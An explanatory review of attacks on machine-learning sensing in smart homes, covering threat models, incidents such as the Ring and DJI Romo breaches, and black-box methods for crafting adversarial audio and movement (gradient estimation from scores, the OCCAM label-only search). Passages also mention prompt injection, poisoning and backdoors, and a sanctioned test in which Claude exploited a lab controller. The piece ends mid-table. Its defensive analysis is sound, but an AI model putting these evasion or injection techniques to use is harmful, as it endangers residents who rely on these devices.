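# Attacks on machine learning in smart home sensing: which ones matter to residents, and how much resilience can be claimed

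## What do smart homes sense, and where does machine learning come in?

A smart home is a dwelling with networked devices that measure what happens inside it and act on the measurements. *SoK*, a review of home sensing by He, Zhao and colleagues, divides the equipment into sensors, such as motion detectors and microphones, and actuators, such as lights and locks, which carry out commands. Rules connect the two, for example by turning on the hall light when someone enters after dark. A heating rule can use a thermometer reading directly. Sound, video and radio measurements are harder to use, because no short rule reliably separates a fall from someone dropping onto a sofa. For these signals, manufacturers use machine learning. They collect examples labelled with the right answers, and a training program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs match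 those answers. The result is learned perception, which is software that turns sensor signals into a judgement such as "person at the door" or "someone fell".

Models that interpret sensor data make mistakes on their own, and people can also cause mistakes deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it, often by a change people would not notice. The change is called a perturbation. Adversarial examples against spam filters date to 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks.

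### What each device detects

A voice assistant runs several models in sequence. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual chain. One model scans the microphone signal for a wake word such as "Hey Siri". If the product has speaker verification, it compares the voice with an enrolled person's and accepts it if the similarity passes a preset threshold. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and another model extracts the command. The home then switches a light, opens a door or adjusts the air conditioning. In many newer assistants, a large language model extracts the command.

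Cameras and video doorbells classify what is in the picture as a person, an animal, a vehicle or a parcel, and some products also identify individual household members by face. They usually respond by sending a phone notification, saving a clip or turning on an outdoor light.

Door contacts are simpler and use no model. A magnet on the door holds a switch in the frame, and opening the door releases it. The common infrared motion sensor responds to moving body heat and needs no training either, but it tends to miss people who keep still. THIRDREALITY (2026) describes bathroom lights turning off while someone stands motionless. The company sells presence sensors to fix this problem, but the complaint is familiar.

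Radar sensors can pick up movements as small as typing. According to TuttoTech's *Aqara FP400* (2026), a radar sensor that went on sale in September 2026 tracks up to ten people in a room of up to 10 by 8 metres, distinguishes standing, sitting and lying, and can detect falls. Wi-Fi equipment can also detect movement, because a moving body changes the radio signal between two devices. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) covers models that use those changes to infer activities and identify people by their gait. Smart homes use presence detection to control lights, heating, curtains and security routines.

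Watches and pendants carry accelerometers, and models use the readings to recognise walking, sleep or a fall. Robot vacuums map the floor with lasers or cameras, and the better-equipped ones classify obstacles so they can steer around a cable or a shoe.

Much of a model's output never reaches the rule. According to TuttoTech, when the Aqara sensor joins another company's platform over the wireless standard Thread, it passes on only overall occupancy and the light level. A rule that receives "occupied" runs the same way whether the model was nearly certain or barely over its threshold.

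### One reading through a fall detector

Falls cause an estimated 684,000 deaths a year worldwide, and lying on the floor for a long time afterwards makes the outcome worse, so researchers have studied automatic fall detection heavily. Of 80 studies in the systematic review *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, 43 used wearable sensors and 30 used sensors in the room, most often cameras. *costream* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for detecting falls with a sensor on the lower back.

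The signal comes from an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes 100 times a second. In preprocessing, the software combines the axes into a single magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), which hardly depends on the sensor's orientation. It then cuts the stream into three-second windows of 300 numbers each, starting one second apart. To filter out quiet stretches, a gate scores a window zero unless the magnitude exceeds 1.4 g (1 g is the pull of gravity) at some point between one and two seconds into it. A person who slides slowly down a wall could therefore go undetected however good the model is.

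The next step is to choose features, the quantities the model takes as input. The simplest choice is the 300 numbers themselves. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) compares other methods, which first compute summaries, such as the spread of values in each part of the window. The model converts the features into a score between 0 and 1. Because windows overlap, each instant takes the highest score of any window that contains it. An alarm begins when that score passes a threshold, such as 0.5, and alarms less than a minute apart merge into one.

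The published procedure ends there. In a home, an automation rule takes over. It might turn on the lights, ask through a speaker whether the person is all right and, if there is no answer, alert a relative or a call centre.

An attacker could intervene at each step. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes group the points where Wi-Fi sensing can be attacked into five layers, from the radio signal up to the deployed system, and a similar division works for fall detectors in general.

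| Step | What an attacker could do | Does the attack target the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Remove, cover or move the sensor; stage a fall; jam or imitate the signal of a radio-based sensor | Only if the false signal is shaped to fool it |
| Preprocessing | Keep a movement below the gate | No |
| Features and score | Craft an input that scores wrongly; tamper with the training beforehand | Yes |
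| Threshold | Lower the sensitivity through the owner's account | No |
| Network link and rule | Insert invented readings, drop real ones, edit the rule | No |
| Alert | Cut the internet connection | No |

False data injection means inserting invented readings through a compromised sensor or network link. It works as well against a door contact as against a system that uses machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity.

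### Misses and false alarms

A fall detector can miss a fall or raise a false alarm. Lowering its alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the *costream* tests on recordings of real falls, the best model caught 74.8% of falls at a threshold of 0.5, with 0.35 false alarms an hour. At a threshold of 0.07, it caught 94%, with 3.41 false alarms an hour.

Over 24 hours, those rates would mean roughly 8 and 82 false alarms. The recordings lasted only twenty minutes each, with a fall near the middle, so a full day that includes sleep would probably produce fewer. False alarms would still outnumber real falls because real falls are so rare. Recording 100 of them takes an estimated 100,000 days of monitoring, or about a thousand days per fall. If the true false-alarm rate were a tenth of the lower figure, a household would still get about 800 false alarms for every fall. *TaFall*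 (2026), which describes a detector based on heat sensing, likewise notes that a false-alarm rate of 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. Its detector accepts a fall only when the model's probability exceeds 95%.

Aderinola and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a question of cost. If one miss is as bad as c false alarms, the best threshold is the one that minimises

false alarms + c × misses.

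They use c = 2 for illustration. The family of a frail person living alone might set it far higher, though repeated false alarms at night might lead them to lower it. Both errors matter because a miss leaves someone on the floor, while a run of false alarms leads people to mute the detector and so miss every later fall. An attacker can exploit either error. A burglar wants the motion sensor to miss them, whereas a harasser may be content to trigger the alarm until the owner switches it off.

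The right balance also depends on the device. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, people wanted locks to refuse anyone unrecognised, but would rather let a stranger work the lights than leave someone in the dark.

Headline accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often a fall detector will miss falls or raise false alarms. Wearable detectors reach 95 to 100% accuracy in studies covered by *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, but mostly with healthy volunteers who fell on purpose. Many tests also use only sensor data from around the fall, so they don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm during the rest of the day.

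### The families of attack

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by when they happen and what the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model while it is in use. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, though evasion outside the laboratory is often crude. Researchers identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

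Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the model learns something false. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which a trigger causes the model to make the error. For example, researchers have trained face recognition to misidentify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses while behaving normally for everyone else. Poisoning is difficult to carry out because it requires some control over training. The documented cases, among them Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's Gmail spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from material outsiders could supply. Wang and colleagues note that attackers normally cannot reach the training data of commercial voice assistants, but they describe one way round this, which is to plant the trigger while a user is enrolling their voice. Sensors that keep adapting to a room after installation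 could, in principle, offer a similar opening.

In model extraction, an attacker submits inputs to a model and records the outputs to learn about its structure and parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. Attackers often use the copy for further attacks.

Other attacks reveal private data. Reconstruction recovers the content of training examples, and membership inference determines whether a given record was among them. If a manufacturer trained its model on recordings from customers' homes, these attacks put those recordings at risk. Language-model assistants are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. NIST lists prompt injection separately, under generative AI.

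All of these attacks depend on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows its structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe its outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as knowing the design but not the parameters. White-box tests show how badly a model can fail in the worst case. An outsider attacking a commercial product normally has only black-box access, and must work from the product's outputs or develop the attack on a substitute model.

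### Why a small change can flip a decision

The simplest kind of model gives each feature a weight, multiplies, and adds everything up:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀ + b

Here x is the list of 300 features from one window, w the list of weights and b a constant. A score above zero means "fall". Suppose that a real fall scores +0.4, that the weights have an average size of 0.02, and that an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one, so that all 300 changes pull in the same direction. Together they move the score by

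0.1 × 0.02 × 300 = 0.6

and +0.4 becomes −0.2. The fall no longer registers.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. With n features, an average weight size m and a largest permitted change ε, the score can move by ε × m × n. Each change stays small, but the combined effect grows with the number of features. Random noise has much less effect because most of it cancels out. With 300 features, weights of size 0.02 and changes of 0.1, a deliberate perturbation can move the score by 0.6. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.1 × 0.02 × √300, or 0.035, which is a seventeenth as much. A detector can therefore cope with years of ordinary noise and still fail against a planned perturbation. In one of the paper's experiments, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from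 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong once the images had been perturbed.

Whether the perturbation suppresses an alarm also depends on the threshold. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities turns +0.4 into 0.60 and −0.2 into 0.45, so the perturbation would suppress an alarm set at 0.5 but not one set at 0.07. With the lower threshold, however, an attacker would need a smaller perturbation to make harmless movement look like a fall.

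Several of the fall detectors in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* end in a linear model, although they transform the signal first. Deep neural networks stack many weighted sums with non-linear steps in between. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks share the weakness of linear models because designers choose steps that behave almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. Close to any input, the network then acts much like a weighted sum. The effective weights differ from one input to the next, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate them, and changing each image in a single calculated step made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. Once the input has moved far enough, the effective weights change, so the product ε × m × n is only an estimate.

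Researchers still disagree about whether near-linearity is the root cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks store more concepts than they have room to keep apart, so each concept slightly disturbs the others. An attacker can make many of these disturbances add up inside the network, much like the terms in the sum above. Their small test models became more vulnerable as this crowding increased. For a realistic image network, they could show only that training it to resist attacks was associated with less crowding. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that crowding is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open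 research question.

The worked example also assumes that the attacker can set every feature separately, which is seldom possible with sound, light or radio waves. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that perturbations designed to be feasible over a real wireless channel succeeded markedly less often than unrestricted ones. Anyone able to edit all 300 readings from the lower-back sensor already controls the device or its data link, and could simply replace the recording of the fall with three seconds of someone sitting still.

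## Who attacks homes, and how do they get in?

Intruders in recorded smart home break-ins have mostly used a guessed password, a login that nobody had cancelled or a fault in a manufacturer's servers. Whether residents should worry about these routes, or about someone deceiving a model, depends on who might want to interfere with their household. Security researchers set this out in a threat model, which covers who the attacker is, what they know, what they can reach and what they want. The table lists seven kinds of attacker. One person can be more than one kind, as when a former partner also set up the cameras.

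| Attacker | Knowledge | Access | Likely goal | Harm to the resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | Leaked passwords and software flaws; nothing about the household | Accounts, exposed devices, the manufacturer's servers | Money, footage to sell, devices to use against others | Spying, threats, extortion |
| Sender of messages or media | An email address, or only that many people will watch a broadcast | Whatever text or sound the assistant processes | Make the assistant act or reveal something | Unwanted actions, leaked private information |
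| Neighbour or passer-by | Visible devices, some habits | Radio signals, sound through a window, outdoor sensors | Snooping, nuisance | Lost privacy, false alarms |
| Burglar at the door | Whether anyone seems to be in | Outdoor devices, then everything indoors | Enter and leave unidentified | Theft, danger if someone is home |
| Guest or installer with leftover access | Where devices are and how they work | A login or door code that still works | Curiosity, convenience, sometimes theft | Months of unnoticed watching |
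| Abusive partner or other household member | Routines, passwords, voices and faces | Every device, often as the account's owner | Control, surveillance, breaking house rules | Fear, loss of independence, violence |
| Supplier's insider | Internal systems | Recordings from many homes | Voyeurism, a favour for someone | Exposure of intimate footage |

Someone who attacks through messages or media usually needs a model to make a mistake, as with prompt injection, which researchers have demonstrated against Google's Gemini assistant. A burglar can either fool a camera's model or cover the lens, and anyone with a working login can bypass the model. These attackers, except perhaps the insider, would not normally know a model's parameters, but a stranger can buy the same product and practise on it, and a household member can try repeatedly at home.

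### Attackers without technical skills

Much security research assumes an expert attacking from a distance. In 2021, He and colleagues modelled threats from people who are already in or near the home and have no special training, such as children, flatmates, guests and cleaners. These people often have a stronger motive than a stranger would, and their goals are modest. For example, a child may want to watch television without permission, or a burglar may want to delete footage of a theft.

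The threat model describes local attackers by their access, expertise and resemblance to someone the system trusts. People with indoor access can watch how residents unlock things, learn where the sensors are and work out the automation rules. A neighbour sees less but may be able to give a voice assistant commands through an open window. Non-experts can replay a recording, hold up a photograph or unplug a device, while experts can also craft adversarial examples or interfere with the physical process a sensor relies on. Resemblance matters because family members look and sound alike, and one man got past a voice-recognition system by imitating his twin.

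An attacker's method depends on whether the home blocks or allows an action by default. If a lock opens only for people it recognises, the attacker has to impersonate a resident. Other rules allow an action unless a sensor detects a reason to stop it. He and colleagues give the example of a stove that anyone except a child may turn on. A child can get around that rule by blocking the sensor instead of impersonating an adult, because a camera with paper over its lens detects no children. A well-designed system would distinguish a blocked view from an empty room, but many sensors cannot.

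Burglars could block, move or jam the sensors of a wireless alarm, which He and colleagues call physical denial of service. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the sensors use, so the hub no longer receives their messages. If a door contact transmits only when the door opens, the hub cannot distinguish a jammed contact from a closed door. A hub that expects regular check-ins can at least detect when they stop. It is unclear how often burglars jam alarms. In the research they surveyed, He and colleagues found no mention of physical denial of service, but they included it because they saw it as a clear threat to access control.

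They had no crime figures, so they argue from opportunity and motive that amateurs should be taken seriously. They leave out network attacks, which other researchers had covered, and domestic abusers who set the access rules themselves. An abuser who owns the account can record a partner without bypassing any controls, and He and colleagues note that protection has to come from outside access control.

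### Passwords and servers

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal accidentally discovered one of the best-documented failures while trying to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. The Verge's original report, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, describes how he used an AI coding tool to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted the token, a digital key that proved he owned his machine, and the servers gave him data from thousands of other people's machines as well. During a demonstration, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. He could reach more than 10,000 devices if DJI's portable power stations are counted.

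Azdoufal said he had been able to drive the vacuums and to watch and listen through them. DJI had blocked that by the time of the demonstration, but given only the serial number of a vacuum that a journalist was reviewing, he could still see that it was cleaning the living room and retrieve an accurate floor plan of the journalist's home. DJI had encrypted the connection between each vacuum and the server, but the server failed to check which customer was allowed to read which machine's messages.

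DJI told The Verge that it had found the flaw itself in late January and finished repairing it on 10 February. It had earlier told the journalist that the problem was solved, about half an hour before Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting to his laptop. DJI also attributed nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI said it had found no evidence of misuse. The Romo already held three security certifications, one of them linked to the European Union's legal requirements for manufacturers. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), DJI paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery, and by late February it had also fixed a flaw that let viewers skip the camera's PIN.

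Password attacks are simpler. In credential stuffing, attackers collect usernames and passwords leaked from one service and try them automatically on another, relying on people to reuse them. In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the camera maker Ring that covered both credential stuffing and automated password guessing. Ring settled for $5.8 million, and the FTC later sent 117,044 refund payments.

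The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that attackers compromised the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020, and went further in at least 910 of them, for example by opening a recording or a live stream. The gap between the two numbers may mean that many attackers were only checking which stolen passwords worked. The complaint also alleges that Ring employees described the 2017 and 2018 attacks as bulk verification of stolen logins, and found that Ring had let a single internet address make thousands of login requests a second. No court tested these allegations at trial.

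Intruders did serious harm to the households whose accounts they entered. Some shouted racist slurs at children through the cameras' loudspeakers, and others threatened a family with violence unless it paid a ransom. About 40% of the 1,250 devices affected in the 910 accounts were models sold for indoor use, although these made up a small part of Ring's range. Ring had offered a second login step since May 2019, but fewer than 2% of customers used it that year.

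The largest camera break-in of recent years also relied on weak passwords, such as "12345". In late 2025, South Korean police arrested four people over intrusions into more than 120,000 cameras, as reported in La Nueva Radio YA's *Hackean 120,000 cámaras desde Corea del Sur para vender contenido íntimo*. The intruders sold intimate footage through foreign websites.

### People who already have access

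Before September 2017, according to the FTC, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open any customer's recordings. In the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of videos from at least 81 women's cameras, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. In May 2018, another employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's former husband. A stronger password would not have prevented this, because the information came from an insider at the supplier.

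Installers can keep access too. Khaleej Times' *UAE home security cameras* (2026) describes how Bhavneet Kaur Sahni's family had someone set up cameras for them in 2023. The cameras worked normally, but eight or nine months later a fault in the recording system led the family to discover that he could still see the footage. He admitted watching and said he had kept the access in case they needed technical help. This is one family's account, but a property manager in the same article thinks that, in holiday homes, access passing unnoticed between guests, contractors and operators is a bigger risk than hacking.

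An abusive partner may have set up the whole system. The person whose email address controls the account can usually watch the cameras, change the door codes and turn off the heating, even after moving out. The devices accept these commands because they come from a valid account. Removing that person's access may alert them, so a victim may need a safety plan before changing any settings.

### Attacks on many devices at once

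Some attackers have no interest in the household whose device they take over. They want the device for a botnet, a group of hijacked devices they can use to flood a website with traffic. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices, including home routers and security cameras, according to CBS News' *Hackers have hijacked grocery store freezers and accessed France's blood banks*. In May 2026, traffic from hijacked Australian home devices flooded the hosting company VentraIP, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The owners may notice only a slow connection. Experts interviewed by CBS News thought it unlikely that hackers would deliberately target an ordinary household, and worried more that one flaw in a popular product could let attackers into every home that has it. Their reassurance is about strangers, so it does not apply to someone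 with a hostile ex-partner.

The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026 did not target homes, but they showed what an attacker can do with many identical machines. On the night of 11 October, attackers altered the controls of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, roughly 700 of them according to Kovacs (2026) in *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*. Press reports cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* describe one shop near Bordeaux where freezer settings went from −22°C to 150°C. A technician there reportedly saw several settings change each second, which suggests automation.

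A second wave followed on 1 and 2 November. Information Age reports that this wave reached food retailers in at least nine European countries, and that attackers raised temperatures as high as 70°C by switching equipment to defrost. The October attacks had also led to fires in about 15 places. France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard of carrying out the October attacks, and Iran denied it.

The attackers sent a defrost command, which commercial refrigeration needs for normal operation, and the controllers carried it out. Cyber Security 360's *Catena del freddo sotto attacco* points out that changing the alarm settings at the same time can keep staff from learning of the rising temperature until the food has spoiled. An intruder in a smart home could likewise turn the heating off and mute the low-temperature warning without deceiving a sensor. Amir Preminger of the industrial security company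 Claroty told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack was deliberate but not sophisticated.

Claroty had examined one of the affected product families before the French attacks. Its *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* reports 2,765 Danfoss controllers reachable from the public internet and three software flaws, which Danfoss has since fixed. After the attacks, Claroty tested how quickly an AI model could reproduce those flaws, an experiment described in Zaltzman (2026), *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained full control of a laboratory controller in 28 minutes for about six dollars, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars*.

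The researchers gave the model the controller's software and references to the known flaws, and when it pursued a wrong approach they redirected it and supplied another analysis tool. The test measures how easily someone can turn a published flaw into a working break-in. It does not show that the attackers used AI, and Zaltzman describes how they got into the French systems as unconfirmed. The practical risk is to owners who install updates late, because attackers can now exploit a flaw very soon after it is published.

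Criminals are already using AI for ordinary hacking. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes a group accused of stealing 8.2 million records from hospitals, universities and companies. Police said the alleged ringleader's heavy use of generative AI from August greatly increased the scale of the operation. The victims were organisations, but the same tools make it easier to find flaws in home devices, as Azdoufal discovered by accident.

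### Reading routines from encrypted traffic

An outsider can sometimes learn what a household is doing without breaking into anything. Encryption hides the content of messages, but anyone along their path can still see when a device transmits, how much it sends and where the data goes. Drawing conclusions from these patterns is called traffic analysis. The household's internet provider can do it, and so can anyone who controls the router. A person nearby with a Wi-Fi receiver can also pick up the encrypted transmissions between a device and the router, along with hardware addresses that often identify the manufacturer.

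The observer first separates the traffic by device, using hardware addresses or the servers that each device contacts, and then matches bursts of data to events. In an invented example, a video doorbell sends almost nothing while the porch is empty and uploads about 4 megabytes whenever its model recognises a person. The observer can therefore tell when the model has recognised someone, without access to the pictures or the model. Uploads at 8:10 and 17:40 every weekday suggest when the residents leave and return, and ten days without any suggest a holiday.

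A more accurate model can make this worse. If the doorbell uploads a clip whenever a cat passes, its bursts of traffic reveal little about people. Once the model ignores cats, each burst is a fairly reliable sign that someone is at the door. Devices that transmit on a fixed schedule reveal less. The Romo sent status messages every three seconds, so their timing alone would reveal little, although a live video stream would stand out. Manufacturers can disguise events by sending dummy data or delaying uploads, but dummy data uses bandwidth and battery power, and a doorbell notification is of little use if it arrives ten minutes late.

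A burglar may find it easier to watch the house from a parked car than to analyze its network traffic. Traffic analysis is more useful to someone who wants to monitor a household from a distance for months, or many households at once.

### Why there are so few recorded attacks on home models

None of the incidents above involved a deceived model, but attacks on models could still matter in homes if people wouldn't have noticed them.

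Suppose N attacks take place and each has a probability r of being publicly reported. The chance that none is reported is roughly e^(−N × r), which falls to 5% when N × r reaches 3. If one attack in ten is reported, the absence of reports makes more than about 30 attacks unlikely. About 3,000 attacks would still have a 5% chance of producing no reports if only one in a thousand were reported.

The value of r depends on what the attack does. A family will call the police if a stranger shouts at their child through a camera, but nobody suspects an attacker when a fall detector misses a fall, because even the best detectors miss some. The detector's log would show the same three seconds of "no fall" whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary mistake. An investigator would need the original signal to find out more, but many devices discard it. Discarding it is good for privacy, and He and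 colleagues count short retention in a sensor's favour.

Even conventional intrusions can go unnoticed. The FTC concluded that Ring did not know how often staff had improperly viewed videos before February 2019, because it had not monitored their access. Still, a login usually leaves a server record that investigators can examine later, which is how someone could arrive at a figure such as 910 accounts. Somebody has to review a model's decisions to find its mistakes, as researchers did with the phishing detector's uncertain cases. Makers of home sensors could do the same, with their customers' consent.

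The other likely reason is that attackers have easier routes. Someone who can enter an account with a reused password has no reason to spend weeks crafting a sound that a speech model mishears. In an internal document quoted by the FTC, Ring employees predicted that if the company slowed attackers down, "they will definitely look elsewhere". At first, attackers would probably turn to another manufacturer with weaker logins. As long as such manufacturers exist, few strangers will have a financial reason to attack models.

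Published research is little help in deciding which threats are real. Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices*, examined 543 papers, 253 of which focused on attacks. They classed the evidence in 112 of those as laboratory work, in 51 as simulation and in 71 as expert speculation. Only five papers used real-world evidence. Yet most of the attacks in the review were conventional ones on networks and devices, which criminals certainly carry out, so a shortage of field evidence does not show that a threat is imaginary.

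By contrast, counting entries in incident databases can lead to overestimates of how often AI models fail. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) lists the Romo flaw as an AI incident because the vacuum navigates autonomously, although the fault was in authentication.

The record suggests that strangers attacking many homes at once have so far had little need to deceive models. It provides much less evidence about a determined person close to one household.

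### Judging an attack link by link

An attack that exploits a model harms someone only if five steps succeed. The attacker must have access to the home or its devices. The altered input must still work after delivery through real air, light or radio. The model must make the intended error. The home's settings must allow that error to trigger an action, and the action must cause harm. The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

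Conventional attacks follow the same chain, but without an error by the model. In the Romo case, Azdoufal had access and the servers permitted far too much, but little harm followed because he reported what he found.

In this worked example, a former flatmate wants to get into a house while the resident is out. The front door has a smart lock that accepts commands from a voice assistant and a phone app. The flatmate could play an altered recording through an open window or try an old app login. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

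| Link | Question | Altered recording | Old login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Is a window open, or does the login still work? | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Delivery | Does the sound or command arrive intact? | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Model error | Does the assistant hear the intended command? | 0.4 | 1 (no error needed) |
| Permitted action | May this route open the lock? | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harm | Does the flatmate get in before anyone reacts? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
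| Product | | 0.002, or 1 in 500 | 0.0675, or about 1 in 15 |

A laboratory study of the recording attack would typically report only how often the model is fooled, as an attack success rate of 40%. If better techniques doubled that rate to 80%, the overall chance of success would rise to 1 in 250, and the old login would still be about 17 times as likely to work. The resident's best first step is to cancel the login. The recording then becomes the attacker's more promising route, and switching off voice unlocking blocks it no matter how easily the speech model is fooled.

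The flatmate may also try more than once. If the assistant has a 40% chance of mishearing each of five independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of mishearing at least one, which raises the overall figure for the recording to about 1 in 220. Repeated attempts don't help if the recording fails for a reason that never changes, such as a wall that muffles it.

Scale also changes the comparison. A stranger with a 1 in 1,000 chance per account can try a million accounts and get into about a thousand, whereas the flatmate targets one home. The product also leaves out how bad the harm would be. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, a 1 in 500 chance of an unlocked door may be worse than a 1 in 15 chance that a stranger sees the hallway.

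## How can an outsider fool a model they cannot see?

In the flatmate example, the altered recording had a 40% chance of making the assistant mishear. To make such a recording, the flatmate must find out which changes to a sound push the speech model towards the wanted command. Someone with white-box access can calculate these changes, but an outsider must infer them from what the product reveals, which may be a confidence score, only a final answer, or nothing at all. Researchers have found methods for all three cases.

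### When the product reveals a score

Some online speech services return a confidence score with each transcript. An attacker can submit slightly different inputs, known as queries, and watch how the score changes. Let f(x) be the score for the answer the attacker wants when the input is x. The attacker raises the i-th value of the input by a small amount h and calculates

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

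where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. This is the method of finite differences. Repeating it for every value gives an estimate of the gradient, the list of slopes that shows which way to change each value. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and measures again, because the slopes change as the input moves.

One second of audio sampled at 16 kHz contains 16,000 values. A full estimate needs one query for the unaltered sound and one for each value, so each step takes 16,001 queries. An early white-box attack on speech recognition took about 1,000 steps, which would require about 16 million queries at this rate.

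Random directions make the estimate much cheaper. The attacker changes all 16,000 values at once in a random pattern u, and checks whether the score rises or falls. After n patterns, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/n) × Σ [(f(x + h·uₖ) − f(x)) / h] × uₖ

Patterns that raised the score count positively and those that lowered it count negatively, so their sum points partly along the true gradient. For n patterns and an input of d values, its alignment with that gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), where 1 would be perfect. With 100 patterns and 16,000 values, the alignment is only 0.08. A step therefore raises the score about 8% as much as an equally long step along the exact gradient, but it takes only 101 queries. Thirteen such steps raise the score about as much as one exact step, using 1,313 queries instead of 16,001. The resulting perturbation is louder, because most of each step is perpendicular to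 the gradient.

FakeBob, an attack on speaker recognition, estimates gradients from random directions. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), it succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older type of system but needed thousands of queries for each recording.

These methods fail if the provider rounds the scores coarsely or stops returning them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary customers may have no use for the scores, and that several commercial services already return only the final text. Providers can also limit the number of queries or look for thousands of nearly identical ones.

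### When only the answer is visible

A transcript usually stays the same after a tiny change to the sound, so finite differences give zero almost everywhere. Decision-based search avoids this by starting with an input that already produces the wanted answer, such as a synthetic voice clearly speaking the command. The attacker then makes it as similar as possible to a harmless recording without losing that answer. Zheng and colleagues write the goal as minimising

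L(x′) = D(x′, x) if f(x′) = t, and infinity otherwise

where x is the harmless recording, x′ the altered one, t the wanted transcript and D the distance between the recordings.

The OCCAM attack first blends a recording of the command with a harmless one. If an equal mixture still produces the command, it tries a mixture closer to the harmless recording. If not, it moves back towards the command. Each step halves the remaining range, so fifteen steps locate the point where the model's output changes, with an error of at most 1/32,768 of the original distance between the recordings. OCCAM then tries small random changes and keeps those that bring the sound closer to the harmless recording while the model still recognizes the command. Searching all the sound's values together would take too long, so it works on groups of them in turn.

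The same approach works on human movement. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, altered sequences of joint positions so that a model misclassified the activity. Their search alternates a random step with a step towards the original movement,

x″ = x′ + β(x − x′)

and reduces β whenever the wrong label disappears. It then corrects the pose so that bone lengths stay the same and joints bend only as far as human joints can. In principle, a person could perform the resulting movement in front of a camera, though matching a computed movement closely enough would be difficult.

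The original OCCAM paper presents two attacks that differ in how many queries they need. OCCAM itself used 30,000 queries per recording on most speech recognition services and 10,000 on Google's, all sent as audio files. NI-OCCAM used no queries, and the researchers played its recordings aloud to voice assistants from about 15 cm away. The two attacks explain why Wang and colleagues write that OCCAM needs up to 30,000 queries to compromise a commercial service, but elsewhere that it works without any interaction with the target.

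OCCAM's 100% success rate is weak evidence of its quality, because five other label-only methods also scored 100% in the same test, as one would expect when the search starts from a recording that already works as an attack. The queries are used to make the perturbation quieter. With OCCAM, the original recording had on average 27 times the power of the perturbation, compared with 4 to 7 times for the other five methods.

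The table converts the query counts listed by Zheng and colleagues into playing time, assuming one query every ten seconds. The first row repeats the calculation above.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | Queries | Time if played aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
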